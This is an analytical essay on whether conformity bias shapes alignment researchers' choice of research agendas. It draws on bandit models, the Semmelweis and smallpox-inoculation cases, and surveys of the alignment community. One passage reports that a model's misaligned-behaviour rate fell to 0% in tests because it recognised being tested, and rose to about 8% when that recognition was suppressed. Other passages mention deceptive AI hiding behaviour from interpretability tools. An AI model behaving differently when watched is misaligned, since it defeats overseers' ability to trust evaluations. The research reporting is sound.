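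The differences between groups are just as hard to interpret. A famous scientist may revise her scores less because she knows more, or because she is used to other people deferring to her. The scientists in these experiments were also scoring other people's projects. No experiment has randomly varied what scientists believe their colleagues think of a method and then recorded which method they use in their own research.

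### Hand-washing in Vienna

Historical cases involve real scientists making real choices, but they have no control group, and a writer with a model in mind may pick out the facts that fit it. O'Connor and Weatherall use two cases from medicine to illustrate conformity, but both also fit other explanations.

Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian physician, began work at the Vienna General Hospital in 1846. According to the Behavioral Scientist article, the hospital had two maternity clinics that treated poor women for free if they agreed to be attended by students. Student doctors worked in Semmelweis's clinic and midwives in the other. Childbed fever killed about 10% of the patients in his clinic and 3% to 4% in the midwives' clinic. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital also did better than the student doctors' patients.

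In March 1847, a colleague of Semmelweis died of something very like childbed fever after a small cut during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that doctors, who often went straight from autopsies to the maternity ward, were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands, and he made them wash in a chlorinated solution. According to tables he published later, about 11% of his clinic's patients died in 1846 and a little over 1% in 1848, when the death rate was no higher than in the midwives' clinic. Most physicians nevertheless rejected his explanation, and he lost his post.

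O'Connor and Weatherall read this as a case of conformity. The physicians, most of them upper-class gentlemen, took offence at the idea that their hands were unclean, and none wanted to step outside the norm. By a rough calculation from the death rates, if each patient's survival counts as a success, the midwives' clinic did better by about 6.5 percentage points. In a group of ten colleagues, a doctor who knew of that advantage would still not change his practice if k were above 0.065/18, or about 0.004, so mild conformity is enough to produce the result in the model.

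The weak point in the Semmelweis case is the evidence about what the doctors privately believed. O'Connor and Weatherall write that some of Semmelweis's colleagues may have thought hand-washing worked but feared censure if they adopted it, though they give no example of such a doctor. Conformity bias, as the models define it, requires a gap between what people believe and what they do, so doctors who sincerely rejected hand-washing would not be an example of it.

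There is good evidence that many of the doctors sincerely rejected Semmelweis's explanation. They had their own theories of the disease, which did not involve invisible particles from corpses. Carl Braun, who took over Semmelweis's position, listed thirty causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses twenty-eighth. Someone with such a list could accept that deaths had fallen in 1847 and still attribute the fall to something else, since epidemics of the fever came and went. In the bandit model, this corresponds to a researcher who starts with large values of α and β, so that new data barely change their beliefs.

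Distrust of Semmelweis also played a part, and he gave people reasons for it. The historian and surgeon Sherwin Nuland argues in *The Doctors' Plague* (2003) that Semmelweis did much to defeat his own cause. His colleague Ferdinand von Hebra published the first announcement of his findings in late 1847, and Semmelweis did not publish a full account until 1861. He then wrote open letters accusing leading obstetricians of murder. This casts doubt on the Behavioral Scientist article's claim that he gave other scientists as much evidence as they could possibly desire.

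Semmelweis was also less isolated than the usual story suggests. The pathologist Carl von Rokitansky, the physician Josef Škoda and Hebra, all among the most eminent doctors in Vienna, supported him. In Asch's experiments, a single ally removed most of the pressure to conform. If fear of colleagues had been the main obstacle, these doctors' support should have freed many others to try hand-washing.

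Another explanation is that the doctors were not harmed by their mistake. The women who died were poor and had no connection with the doctors' families or friends, but accepting Semmelweis's theory meant accepting that they had killed their own patients. Gustav Michaelis, an obstetrician in Kiel, accepted it and introduced handwashing there. He came to believe that he had infected a cousin who died after he delivered her baby, and he killed himself in 1848. A doctor could have rejected the theory to spare himself that conclusion, regardless of what his colleagues thought.

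These explanations can all be true. Conformity may have kept some doubters quiet, and doctors who heard only confident denials from their teachers would have had a reason, though a poor one, to think the evidence against Semmelweis was strong. But even without conformity bias, strong prior beliefs, a quarrelsome advocate and victims with little social standing would probably have been enough to delay hand-washing for years.

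### Smallpox inoculation in England

Variolation meant deliberately infecting a healthy person with matter from a smallpox sore, through a scratch in the skin. This usually caused a mild illness that protected against the more dangerous natural disease. O'Connor and Weatherall describe how Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an English aristocrat who had been scarred by smallpox and had lost her brother to it, came across the practice in Turkey. She had her son variolated there with the help of the physician Charles Maitland.

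When Lady Mary Wortley Montagu promoted variolation in England in 1721, physicians resisted. In O'Connor and Weatherall's account, even Charles Maitland, the surgeon who had variolated her son, was unwilling to perform it in front of his English colleagues. Montagu then persuaded her friend Caroline, Princess of Wales, to have two of her daughters variolated. The practice spread quickly among the nobility, especially those who knew the two women. O'Connor and Weatherall conclude that the spread had relatively little to do with evidence, and that conformity first slowed the practice and then helped it spread.

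Maitland's behaviour is the best evidence for their reading, because he seems to have believed the same thing in both countries but acted on it in only one. The Semmelweis case lacks this gap between belief and action. But Maitland did variolate Montagu's daughter in London in the spring of 1721, though he was reluctant and wanted other physicians there as witnesses. He may have feared his colleagues' scorn, but he may also have feared taking the blame alone if the child died.

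In August 1721, doctors variolated six prisoners at Newgate who had agreed to it in exchange for their freedom, and all six survived. A trial on orphaned children followed. Hans Sloane, the king's physician, supervised the work, and Caroline had her daughters variolated only afterward, in April 1722. An aristocrat who followed her example could reason that the princess had access to the best doctors in the country and would not risk her children's lives. Following her for these reasons was informational influence rather than just fashion, and it was reasonable. In *The Adoption of Inoculation for Smallpox in England and France* (1957), Genevieve Miller gives physicians and the Royal Society more of the credit, and Montagu less, than the popular story does.

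The resistance also has explanations other than conformity. O'Connor and Weatherall themselves mention distrust of the source, since English physicians had little interest in a practice of Turkish women that an English woman recommended. In 1722, the London physician William Wagstaffe dismissed variolation as the custom of ignorant women in an uneducated country. Someone who discounts evidence for this reason behaves like the researchers in the distrust models and isn't trying to please his colleagues. More reports from Turkey would probably not have changed Wagstaffe's mind.

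Doctors also had medical reasons to hesitate. Variolation gave healthy people a dangerous disease, and some of them died. James Jurin, the secretary of the Royal Society, collected figures during the 1720s and found that about one in fifty of those variolated died, against roughly one in six of those who caught smallpox naturally. Variolation was therefore much safer for anyone likely to catch the disease. But doctors in 1721 did not have these figures, only foreign reports and a handful of cases.

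Doctors faced different risks here than in Vienna. If a doctor did nothing and a child later caught smallpox, nobody blamed him. If he variolated a healthy child who then died, everybody knew he had made the decision, and a son of the Earl of Sunderland did die after variolation in 1722. A doctor in this position loses more when a child dies after variolation than when an untreated child catches smallpox, even if he doesn't care what his colleagues think and knows that variolation saves more lives.

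Despite royal approval, fewer than a thousand people in Britain had undergone the procedure by the end of the 1720s, and it became common only decades later. If the princess's example had set off the kind of rapid switch that occurs in the simulations when the majority shifts, adoption should have been faster. Her example persuaded a small circle of people who knew her, while most families and doctors kept weighing a small, immediate risk against a larger one that might never come.

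## How well the models' assumptions match alignment research

A doctor in Vienna could count how many of his patients survived, so Weatherall and O'Connor could model hand-washing as one arm of a bandit, with the survival rate as its success rate. Alignment researchers often have no outcome that is as easy to count. The bandit model also assumes that researchers see their neighbours' results, choose among a handful of options, benefit directly from choosing well, and can switch without penalty. Alignment research departs from all of these assumptions to some degree, and the effects of these departures don't all go in the same direction.

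### Whether researchers can tell success from failure

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number go up" work, researchers try to raise a score. In normal science, they run experiments and argue about what the results mean, but usually reach agreement. In conceptual research, such as planning for AI systems that don't exist yet, people can only think and argue, with no result to settle the question. Carlsmith finds all three in alignment research. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, who said that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and still couldn't tell who was right.

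Some alignment work produces numerical results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used public benchmarks to score methods for reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, names other measurable areas in *Alignment is not solved*. But he reports that much effort in 2025 brought little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", where good work is difficult to grade.

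A clear test result can still be misleading. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

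The DeepMind team had a similar problem. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features in the hope that each has a clear meaning. The usual scores measured how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activity. These scores improved, but the team couldn't say what an improvement meant. It learned more from predictions it could check. For example, it predicted that detectors built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't.

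The team now recommends judging interpretability by such checkable tasks, but others dispute this. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that chasing a metric will crowd out the attempt to understand models. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that work on problems company leaders and governments already understand may have low or even negative value, because they would probably hold back a system until those problems were solved. On this view, a better benchmark score could do harm by bringing deployment closer while less obvious problems remain.

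Researchers also disagree about how much remains to be done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI says current alignment is not good enough for AI systems to take over the research.

Conformity is a bigger concern when results are unclear. In the models, a researcher leaves a popular agenda only if she thinks another is better by more than her conformity barrier. If she starts out unsure and the evidence barely changes her mind, she chooses the agenda her peers approve of. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 55% success rate from a known rate of 50% takes about 800 trials. Weatherall and O'Connor's ten simulated researchers, each running five trials per round, complete that many in 16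 rounds. Twenty alignment researchers who each finish four projects a year would need ten years, even if they all worked on one agenda and agreed about which projects had succeeded.

In the model, success depends only on the world, but in conceptual work colleagues also help decide what counts as success. A researcher who wants to agree with them may come to rate their favoured agenda more highly. Her private and public rankings will then match, even though a wish for approval shaped both.

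### What researchers see of each other's work

Much of the evidence in alignment research is public. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the firm Arb Research went through a year of alignment preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. It collected more than 2,000 links and kept about 700. But the reviewers used only public information and say they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write up as a paper.

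Failures are harder to find. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post thanked the team for explaining its change of direction because "Most people pivot quietly." Unreported failures can mislead researchers even if nobody cares about approval. Suppose that agenda A succeeds 50% of the time and agenda B 55%, and that researchers on B publish everything while those on A publish all their successes but only half their failures. Out of 100 projects on A, readers see 50 successes and 25 failures, so A appears to succeed 67% of the time. An honest reader will sincerely believe that A is better and choose it over B.

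Researchers also can't easily tell what their colleagues think. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* (2026) found that people had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. Listeners in Mohseni and Williams's model know what each speaker's neighbours are declaring, so they can discount an opinion that matches what those neighbours say. A researcher who misjudges which views are popular will discount the wrong opinions.

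The bandit model with shared data fits benchmark work fairly well, so its conclusion about the harm of conformity applies there unchanged. That conclusion is weaker where researchers mostly see which topics their colleagues choose, because copying a colleague can pass on evidence she has not published. These researchers face a greater risk of an information cascade.

Evidence about a problem can appear even if nobody is researching it. If companies release models that deceive their users, people will notice even if nobody studies deception. But there will be no new evidence about a remedy unless someone tries it.

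### Dozens of agendas

Arb Research lists more than seventy agendas with public results in the year to November 2025. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and they say that uncertainty about which directions to pursue is one thing holding back progress. In Weatherall and O'Connor's models, communities under conformity did worse as the number of options grew, so the warning would be much stronger if alignment researchers were all choosing one agenda from a list of seventy.

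In practice, a researcher usually compares a few agendas that suit her skills, and many agendas address the same problem. The website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values but only six to the difficulty of building systems that accept correction.

A variety of research agendas also weakens the pressure to conform. In Weatherall and O'Connor's formula, colleagues who work on neither A nor B add nothing to the barrier between the two. If three of a researcher's nine colleagues work on A, one on B and five on other agendas, the barrier to choosing B is only 4k, against 18k if all nine work on A. This doesn't hold if her own team or office has settled on one agenda, so polarisation between teams is a more realistic worry than a false consensus across the whole field.

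The models also assume that one option is best for everybody. In alignment, people should almost certainly be divided among several agendas, because different problems need different work and the fiftieth person on an agenda usually adds less than the fifth. Conformity could therefore do harm by drawing too many people into a good agenda, even if nobody is wrong about its value. The simulations don't measure this kind of harm.

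People disagree about how much alignment agendas differ in value. Carlsmith has met some who think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that matters and others who think it is basically irrelevant. Both groups see an enormous gap between agendas, so mild social pressure would not change their choice. The models' warning about conformity applies best to researchers without such firm views, who are more likely to be newcomers.

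### Costs that arrive late

Choosing the wrong agenda does little harm to a researcher in the near term. Weatherall and O'Connor note that people can safely hold false beliefs about climate change for now because the harm lies in the future, and an alignment researcher is in much the same position. If her agenda fails to make very capable systems safe, the harm will come later and fall on everybody, including those who chose better agendas.

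Leike's distinction between present and future problems shows where the consequences of being wrong come quickly. He says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what today's models produce. Someone who trains a commercial model to stop cheating on programming tests soon learns whether she has succeeded, and so do her employer and its customers. Someone who works on supervising systems far more capable than people may wait years for a comparable test. Meanwhile, both need papers, jobs and the good opinion of colleagues.

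The warning therefore applies more strongly to work on future systems than to work on models already in use. It would also apply less to people who care enough about the outcome to treat a distant failure as a personal loss. Garriga-Alonso's departure suggests that some researchers act on their beliefs about what is useful, even to their own disadvantage.

### The price of changing agenda

Simulated researchers can switch from A to B between rounds without losing anything, unlike real researchers. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their previous work. They found this penalty across fields, career stages and funding situations. Lost expertise may contribute to it, but established researchers may also give less attention to outsiders'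 work.

One can add a switching cost, c, to the models. A researcher then moves to B only if

(her estimate for B) − (her estimate for A) > 2k(a − b) + c.

If k is zero and c is 0.05, she will stay with A even though she thinks B is better by 0.04. Her behaviour looks exactly like mild conformity, but she would do the same if nobody knew what she was working on.

Switching is also harder to justify when time is short, and some alignment researchers expect very capable AI within a few years. Suppose a researcher needs half a year to learn a new agenda and produces nothing during that time. If she expects ten more useful years, B need only be about 5% more productive than A to justify switching. With five years left, it must be about 11% more productive, and with one year left, twice as productive. Two people with the same opinion of B may therefore choose differently because they disagree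 about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

Switching research directions is probably getting easier. The DeepMind team says that interpretability researchers' skills and tools transfer well to other safety problems, and it aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working. Leike reports that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code. Chen and colleagues ran AI agents that each proposed and tested methods for about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. With agents like these, a team could test an unpopular idea without anybody leaving the popular one. This would weaken the trap in which evidence about B stops because nobody uses it, but only if a benchmark can score the idea and someone asks the agents to try it.

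When switching approaches is hard, a mistaken choice lasts longer, which strengthens the warning that a community can get stuck. But it weakens the case for blaming conformity, since the difficulty of switching could be the cause.

### Telling conformity from its rivals

A field can converge on an agenda for many reasons. Everyone may know that the agenda is good, or researchers may follow one another in a cascade. Funders may pay for it, employers may hire for it, its tools may be ready to use, or its results may be easier to publish.

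Convergence among researchers proves little about conformity, because AI research agents also converge, and nobody hires or pays them. Chen and colleagues had five agents work on each problem with a shared forum and leaderboard, and the variety of the agents' ideas stayed flat or declined slightly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a longer account of the same study, teams working on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules) settled into one family of methods even when each agent started from a different human idea. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) suggests that such narrowing happens because agents keep choosing the kinds of edit that reliably raise the score, which has nothing to do with approval. However, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models able to solve most tasks alone went along with a group's wrong answers 10.4%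 of the time, and that each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, as people might when using others' answers as evidence.

Conformity predicts four things about researchers besides convergence. Some would privately rank another agenda above the one they work on. They would dissent more in anonymous statements than in signed ones, and more where their colleagues are divided. They would also stay with the popular agenda after learning that another is better. The table shows which other explanations make the same predictions.

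| Explanation | Private ranking differs from actual work | More dissent in anonymous statements | More dissent where colleagues are divided | People stay after learning of contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared good evidence | No | No | Yes, if the evidence there is mixed | No |
| Information cascade | No | No | Yes | No |
| Funding | Yes | Yes, if funders may read signed ones | Only if funders are divided too | Yes |
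| Hiring | Yes | Yes, if employers may read signed ones | Only if employers are divided too | Yes |
| Available tools | Yes | No | Only if both agendas have tools | Yes |
| Ease of publication | Yes | Little difference | Only if reviewers are divided too | Yes |

None of the four signs would settle the matter alone, and more dissent among divided colleagues is the weakest. Colleagues may be divided because the evidence is mixed, in which case honest people will disagree more. People in a cascade also rely more on their own evidence when earlier choices are split.

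If researchers privately rank agenda B above the more popular agenda A but work on A, shared evidence and cascades can't fully explain their choice, because either would lead them to think A is better. But all the practical explanations remain possible. A researcher who depends on grants for A will work on A whatever she thinks of B, even if she has no colleagues. The question also has to be about which agenda is best for her to work on, since she may think B is best for the field but reasonably choose A because her skills suit it or because B already has enough people.

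The comparison between anonymous and signed statements is more useful, because a researcher has no reason to hide that B lacks good tools. But she may well hide her doubts about A from a funder or a future employer. To separate conformity from these career concerns, one could tell some researchers that only their colleagues will see their signed answers, and others that only funders will. If researchers dissent less when colleagues are the audience, conformity is the likelier explanation. In a small field, it would be hard to keep the two audiences separate, since a colleague may later review the researcher's grant application.

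If researchers stick with an approach after seeing contrary evidence, that is strong evidence against a cascade, which should collapse once people see better evidence. Funding, hiring, tools or publication could still explain it, since each can keep a researcher on an approach after she has changed her mind. Researchers with strong prior beliefs will also persist, as Semmelweis's critics did, so an observer must check that researchers have changed their minds before attributing their persistence to any of these factors.

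### An invented example

Every name and number in this example is invented. A field has two agendas, Lantern and Keel. Last year, 800 of its researchers worked on Lantern and the other 200 on Keel. Any of the explanations in the table could account for this split.

An anonymous survey then asks each person which agenda she would choose for herself, given her skills and everything she knows, if pay, tools and other people's opinions were the same for both. All 200 people working on Keel choose it, and so do 300 of the 800 working on Lantern. Shared evidence and cascades can explain why the other 500 work on Lantern, but not why these 300 do. When the same people sign their answers, only 40 of the 300 still choose Keel. The other 260 may fear their colleagues, funders or employers.

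A foundation divides the 300 at random into four groups of 75. It offers two of the groups secure pay for two years and good tools for either agenda. It tells one of these two groups, and one of the two with ordinary funding, that half the field chose Keel anonymously. A year later, it counts how many people in each group have moved to Keel.

| | Not told the survey result | Told the survey result |
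|---|---|---|
| Ordinary funding | 3 of 75 (4%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Secure pay and tools | 18 of 75 (24%) | 39 of 75 (52%) |

Secure pay and tools alone raise the share who move by 20 percentage points, so practical obstacles were holding some people back. The survey result alone raises it by 16 points, and by 28 points among people whose pay is already secure. Those 28 points are the best evidence of conformity in the example, because the two groups being compared have the same money and tools and differ only in their beliefs about their colleagues. Both changes together raise the share by 48 points, more than the 36-point sum of their separate effects, which suggests that some people moved only when both obstacles were removed.

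Even the 28 points need checking, because the news that 500 colleagues prefer Keel is also evidence that Keel is better, and it might have made people more confident in a choice they already favoured. The foundation could ask each person how much better they think Keel is, both before and after they hear the news. If the answers barely change but many people move, informational influence can't explain much of the effect. Some people may also have moved because they now expect more jobs on Keel after the two years, which is a hiring effect.

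Suppose instead that the survey result had made no difference, so that 3 people moved in each group with ordinary funding and 18 in each group with secure pay. Funding and tools would look like the main obstacles, but conformity might still be present. Researchers in Weatherall and O'Connor's formula want to match what their colleagues do, whatever those colleagues privately think, and 800 people would still be working on Lantern. This would be a conformity trap like the one in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment.

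The foundation could test for that kind of conformity by asking each of the 300 to promise, in confidence, to move if at least 150 others do. If hardly anyone will move alone but 200 people make the promise, many of them were waiting for company. They might want company for approval, or because a new agenda goes faster with people to share code and check results. The foundation couldn't tell which from the number of promises, but it could then offer some of these people a small team of collaborators on Keel from the start. Anyone who still waits for the other 150 probably wants something other than help with the work.

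## What alignment researchers report in surveys and first-hand accounts

No published survey appears to have asked alignment researchers the question from the Lantern and Keel example: which agenda would they choose if practical obstacles and other people's opinions played no part? AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, came closest in 2024 with a survey that can be used to look for pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt a view that they wrongly think most others hold. Researchers in that state would feel pressure to conform to an opinion that few of their colleagues have. Detecting it requires asking each person both what she thinks and what she thinks the others think.

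### Researchers' own views and their guesses about others

AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers using an anonymous form (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). It recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites that many alignment researchers read, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. About 80% of the respondents had funding for their work, 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation, and most were under 30.

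Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They saw each statement first as "I think X" and later as "I think the community believes X". The results below come from the fuller account, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

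| Topic | Respondents' own views | What they thought the community believed |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising research directions | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same order |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most expect it |
| Alignment work and work that makes AI more capable | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Fairly hopeful | Not particularly hopeful |
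| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | More than 55% in favour | Lukewarm |

The first row matters most for the choice of research agenda and shows no pluralistic ignorance. Researchers ranked evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) and interpretability highest, and they knew that others did too. This makes it less likely that researchers privately prefer theory and only pretend to favor interpretability.

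But a group can predict its own opinions accurately even if its members know nothing about one another's views. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 favour interpretability, and each of the 100 assumes that everybody agrees with her. Then 60 will say that the community favours interpretability and 40 that it doesn't, so the predictions will match the real opinions exactly. Respondents weren't doing this when asked about AGI, since their predictions differed from their own views, but they may have done it for research directions. AE Studio published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check whether the people who liked an agenda were also the ones who thought it was popular.

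The ranking also covered only a few broad groups of agendas. Researchers might judge the popularity of interpretability correctly and still be wrong about particular methods within it. A respondent who rates interpretability as promising has not said whether she would choose to work on it, or why.

The other rows look like pluralistic ignorance, but an unrepresentative sample could also explain them. Respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, while AE Studio could compare those predictions only with the views of the people who answered. Suppose 400 people work on alignment and 220 of them (55%) expect AGI within five years. If only 50 of the 125 respondents (40%) expect it, respondents who say that most of the community does will be right, but the survey will count them as wrong.

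One reader who gave up on AE Studio's survey halfway argued that busy senior people probably hadn't finished it, because the form was long and the company was little known in the field. AE Studio replied with the figures on funding and a list of respondents' employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This shows that many respondents were working researchers, but not that they resembled the researchers who didn't answer.

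The wording is also imprecise, because someone who thinks 55% of her colleagues expect AGI soon and someone who thinks 95% do could both tick "somewhat agree". AE Studio acknowledges that asking people to predict the full distribution of answers would have been more precise, and two respondents complained that the questions were unclear.

If researchers did misjudge when their colleagues expect AGI, the mistake could affect what they work on. A researcher who expects AGI in fifteen years but thinks her colleagues expect it in four may find it awkward to defend a theoretical project that will take ten. She may also avoid a project that could make AI more capable because she expects colleagues to condemn it, although most wouldn't. AE Studio did not ask whether anyone had changed plans for such reasons.

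AE Studio gave a similar survey to about 250 members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. They rated work on AI risk at 3.84 out of 5 on average, but predicted that the movement would rate it at 4.43. AE Studio points out that the predictions were closer to the main funders' spending than to members' own views. People may judge a group's opinion by what its funders pay for, which would make a funder's preference look like a consensus. In the alignment survey, though, respondents accurately predicted views on research directions, so funding hadn't misled them there.

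AE Studio had a language model summarise respondents' written comments because the company had strong views of its own on the questions. According to the summary, some respondents described the field as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few prominent thinkers, but AE Studio doesn't report how many. The company also suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability partly because progress there is measurable and prestigious. No survey question tested this, and AE Studio's own agenda is among the unpopular ones.

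### Surveys since 2024

Later surveys have covered only researchers' own views, so nobody can tell whether the gaps AE Studio found have closed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, for example, describes a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, about their beliefs on AI risk and their familiarity with safety research.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled their invitees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that the median respondent gave 2033 as the year by which AGI is as likely as not to arrive, and 22% gave 2030 or earlier. Respondents also chose, from a list of 14, up to three areas they thought deserved significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%.

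On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), respondents gave an average of −0.14 for spending on the risk that misaligned AI takes over, the field's classic worry. This surprised the organisers, who had apparently misjudged the people they invited. One commenter thought the wording of the question was to blame, because some people would have taken it to mean more money for everything and others a different division of the same money.

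The same commenter described how such a poll can produce agreement. In the commenter's account, the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by some of the best-known people in that group, polled the guests, and then presented the result as what leaders think. An organiser replied that guests' votes had soon decided which memos got attention and that many guests had probably answered the poll before reading any, but admitted to not having the full data. Comparing answers from before and after the memos went out would show how much the memos mattered.

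CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, ran a poll in 2026 and published the results in *What is the alignment community thinking*. A panel of 14 researchers answered privately, and then readers of the EA Forum cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements, or nearly 100 on each. Both groups used a scale from −5 to +5. Among forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was almost evenly divided, with an average of +0.4.

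The two groups were different people, so comparing them doesn't show whether researchers say one thing in private and another in public. According to one commenter, about five of the 14 panellists also had animal welfare or the welfare of digital minds as their main subject. The 84% is more useful as evidence of open disagreement. If so many readers of this forum doubt a central hope of interpretability researchers and are willing to vote accordingly, then the popularity of that agenda has not stopped people from questioning it.

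CaML did not ask anyone to predict the results, and neither did *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a later round with a panel of 15.

### What interviewees say about independent thought

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, four said that people did not think enough for themselves. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, worried about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers. Daniel Filan complained that newcomers look for the community-approved way of doing things. Ole Jorgensen suspected there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

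Eight of the 17 called the field too insular, meaning that it had too little contact with universities, people working on AI ethics, or the social sciences. This is a different complaint, because a field can be closed to outsiders while its members argue constantly with one another.

The interviewer asked about mistakes, which invited criticism, and respondents who didn't mention conformity may have been thinking about something else. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and which shaped the early field, was available for an interview. Most importantly, the four who complained about conformity were describing other people. Asch's students underestimated how often they had yielded, so researchers may be poor judges of their own conformity, but they can't see why their colleagues hold the views they do either.

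The interviews also contain much open dissent. Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt said, under their own names, that evaluations deserved more work relative to interpretability than they were getting. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that projects based only on theory hadn't worked well and wouldn't in future. The interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected, and concluded that outsiders would underestimate how divided the field is. But the interviewer chose respondents partly for their seniority, and someone applying for a first job may feel less free to criticise a popular agenda than people with established reputations evidently do.

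In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a person who answered a researcher's survey in August 2020 recalls feeling uneasy about giving their true probabilities, for fear of making the community or themselves seem weird. The commenter gave their true probabilities anyway, and believes the survey was anonymous. But after two conversations, the commenter noticed that they had unintentionally given lower probabilities than usual for the early arrival of powerful AI.

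This matches the assumption in Buechel and colleagues' model that people move their stated opinions part of the way towards those of their listeners. It is also the clearest example in these sources of someone saying less than they believed because of how it would sound. But it is one person's memory of a forecast made before ChatGPT, when predicting powerful AI within ten years sounded much stranger than it does now.

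### Deferring to senior people

Deference means adopting somebody's opinion because of who holds it. It is usually informational influence, since the person deferring thinks the other knows more. *Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 poll of EA Forum and LessWrong users, which received 91 answers. Users were asked whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on when advanced AI would arrive. The two most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecast on the subject. Each was at least twice as common as any answer besides these two. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo and Holden Karnofsky followed.

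The pollsters grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions. A respondent who named all three may have thought she was consulting three experts when she was mostly hearing one argument. Condorcet's result that a majority is more likely to be right than its individual members therefore gives her little reason to trust their agreement.

Anyone could answer the poll, and respondents may not have described themselves accurately. One commenter suggested that the poll measured whom people claim to defer to, because admitting to having no view of one's own is embarrassing. The pollsters also didn't clearly distinguish deferring to an argument from being convinced by it. They asked about forecasts, so the answers don't show whom people follow when they choose a research agenda.

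In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), a researcher called Tsvi recalls working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, in about 2016. When people asked why, he would explain how a better theory might eventually help people control what an AI system values. He still thinks that explanation was true, but it wasn't his main reason. He now wishes he had answered "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and that he knew mathematics.

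Tsvi thinks that many people deferred to Yudkowsky in this way, and that as a result the field did too much technical research and too little to persuade the world not to build dangerous AI. He recommends that people keep deferring where they must, but say so. If ten people tell a listener "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X", she can count one opinion and examine Yudkowsky's reasons, but if they say only "I think X", she will count ten. An earlier post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, gives the same advice about forecasts, on the grounds that most people don't have time to work out their own.

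Tsvi also suspects that the apparent consensus on AGI arriving within a decade is partly unreal, since many people believe it only because others seem to. AE Studio's respondents overestimated how many of their colleagues expected AGI within five years, which fits his suspicion. The summit poll fits it less well, because 73% of those leaders thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2035. But other people defer to leaders, and the leaders may have deferred to one another.

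Wei Dai, another long-standing writer on AI safety, objected in the comments that this deference was avoidable. He thought people who meant to spend their careers on AI risk could have studied the strategic questions themselves, and that several of Yudkowsky's mistakes were obvious at the time. He blamed Yudkowsky's confident style and his failure to discourage followers. He also asked Tsvi whether being paid by an organisation that Yudkowsky had founded had played a part. Tsvi replied that being paid had made him feel more obliged not to defer, and that wanting to defer is human nature, partly because it keeps a person in step with the group about what matters. That last reason concerns belonging, so even this account, which is mostly about respect for someone's judgment, includes some normative influence.

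### Whether newcomers should defer

The case for deference is strongest for newcomers to the field. A commenter on *Dangers of deference*, an earlier post by Tsvi, argued that relying on others' judgment is massively more efficient, and probably more accurate, as long as those others are mainstream thinkers and not contrarians. In the post itself, Tsvi grants that deferring often makes sense, but warns that a group whose members all defer will count the same evidence several times and leave many worthwhile possibilities unexplored.

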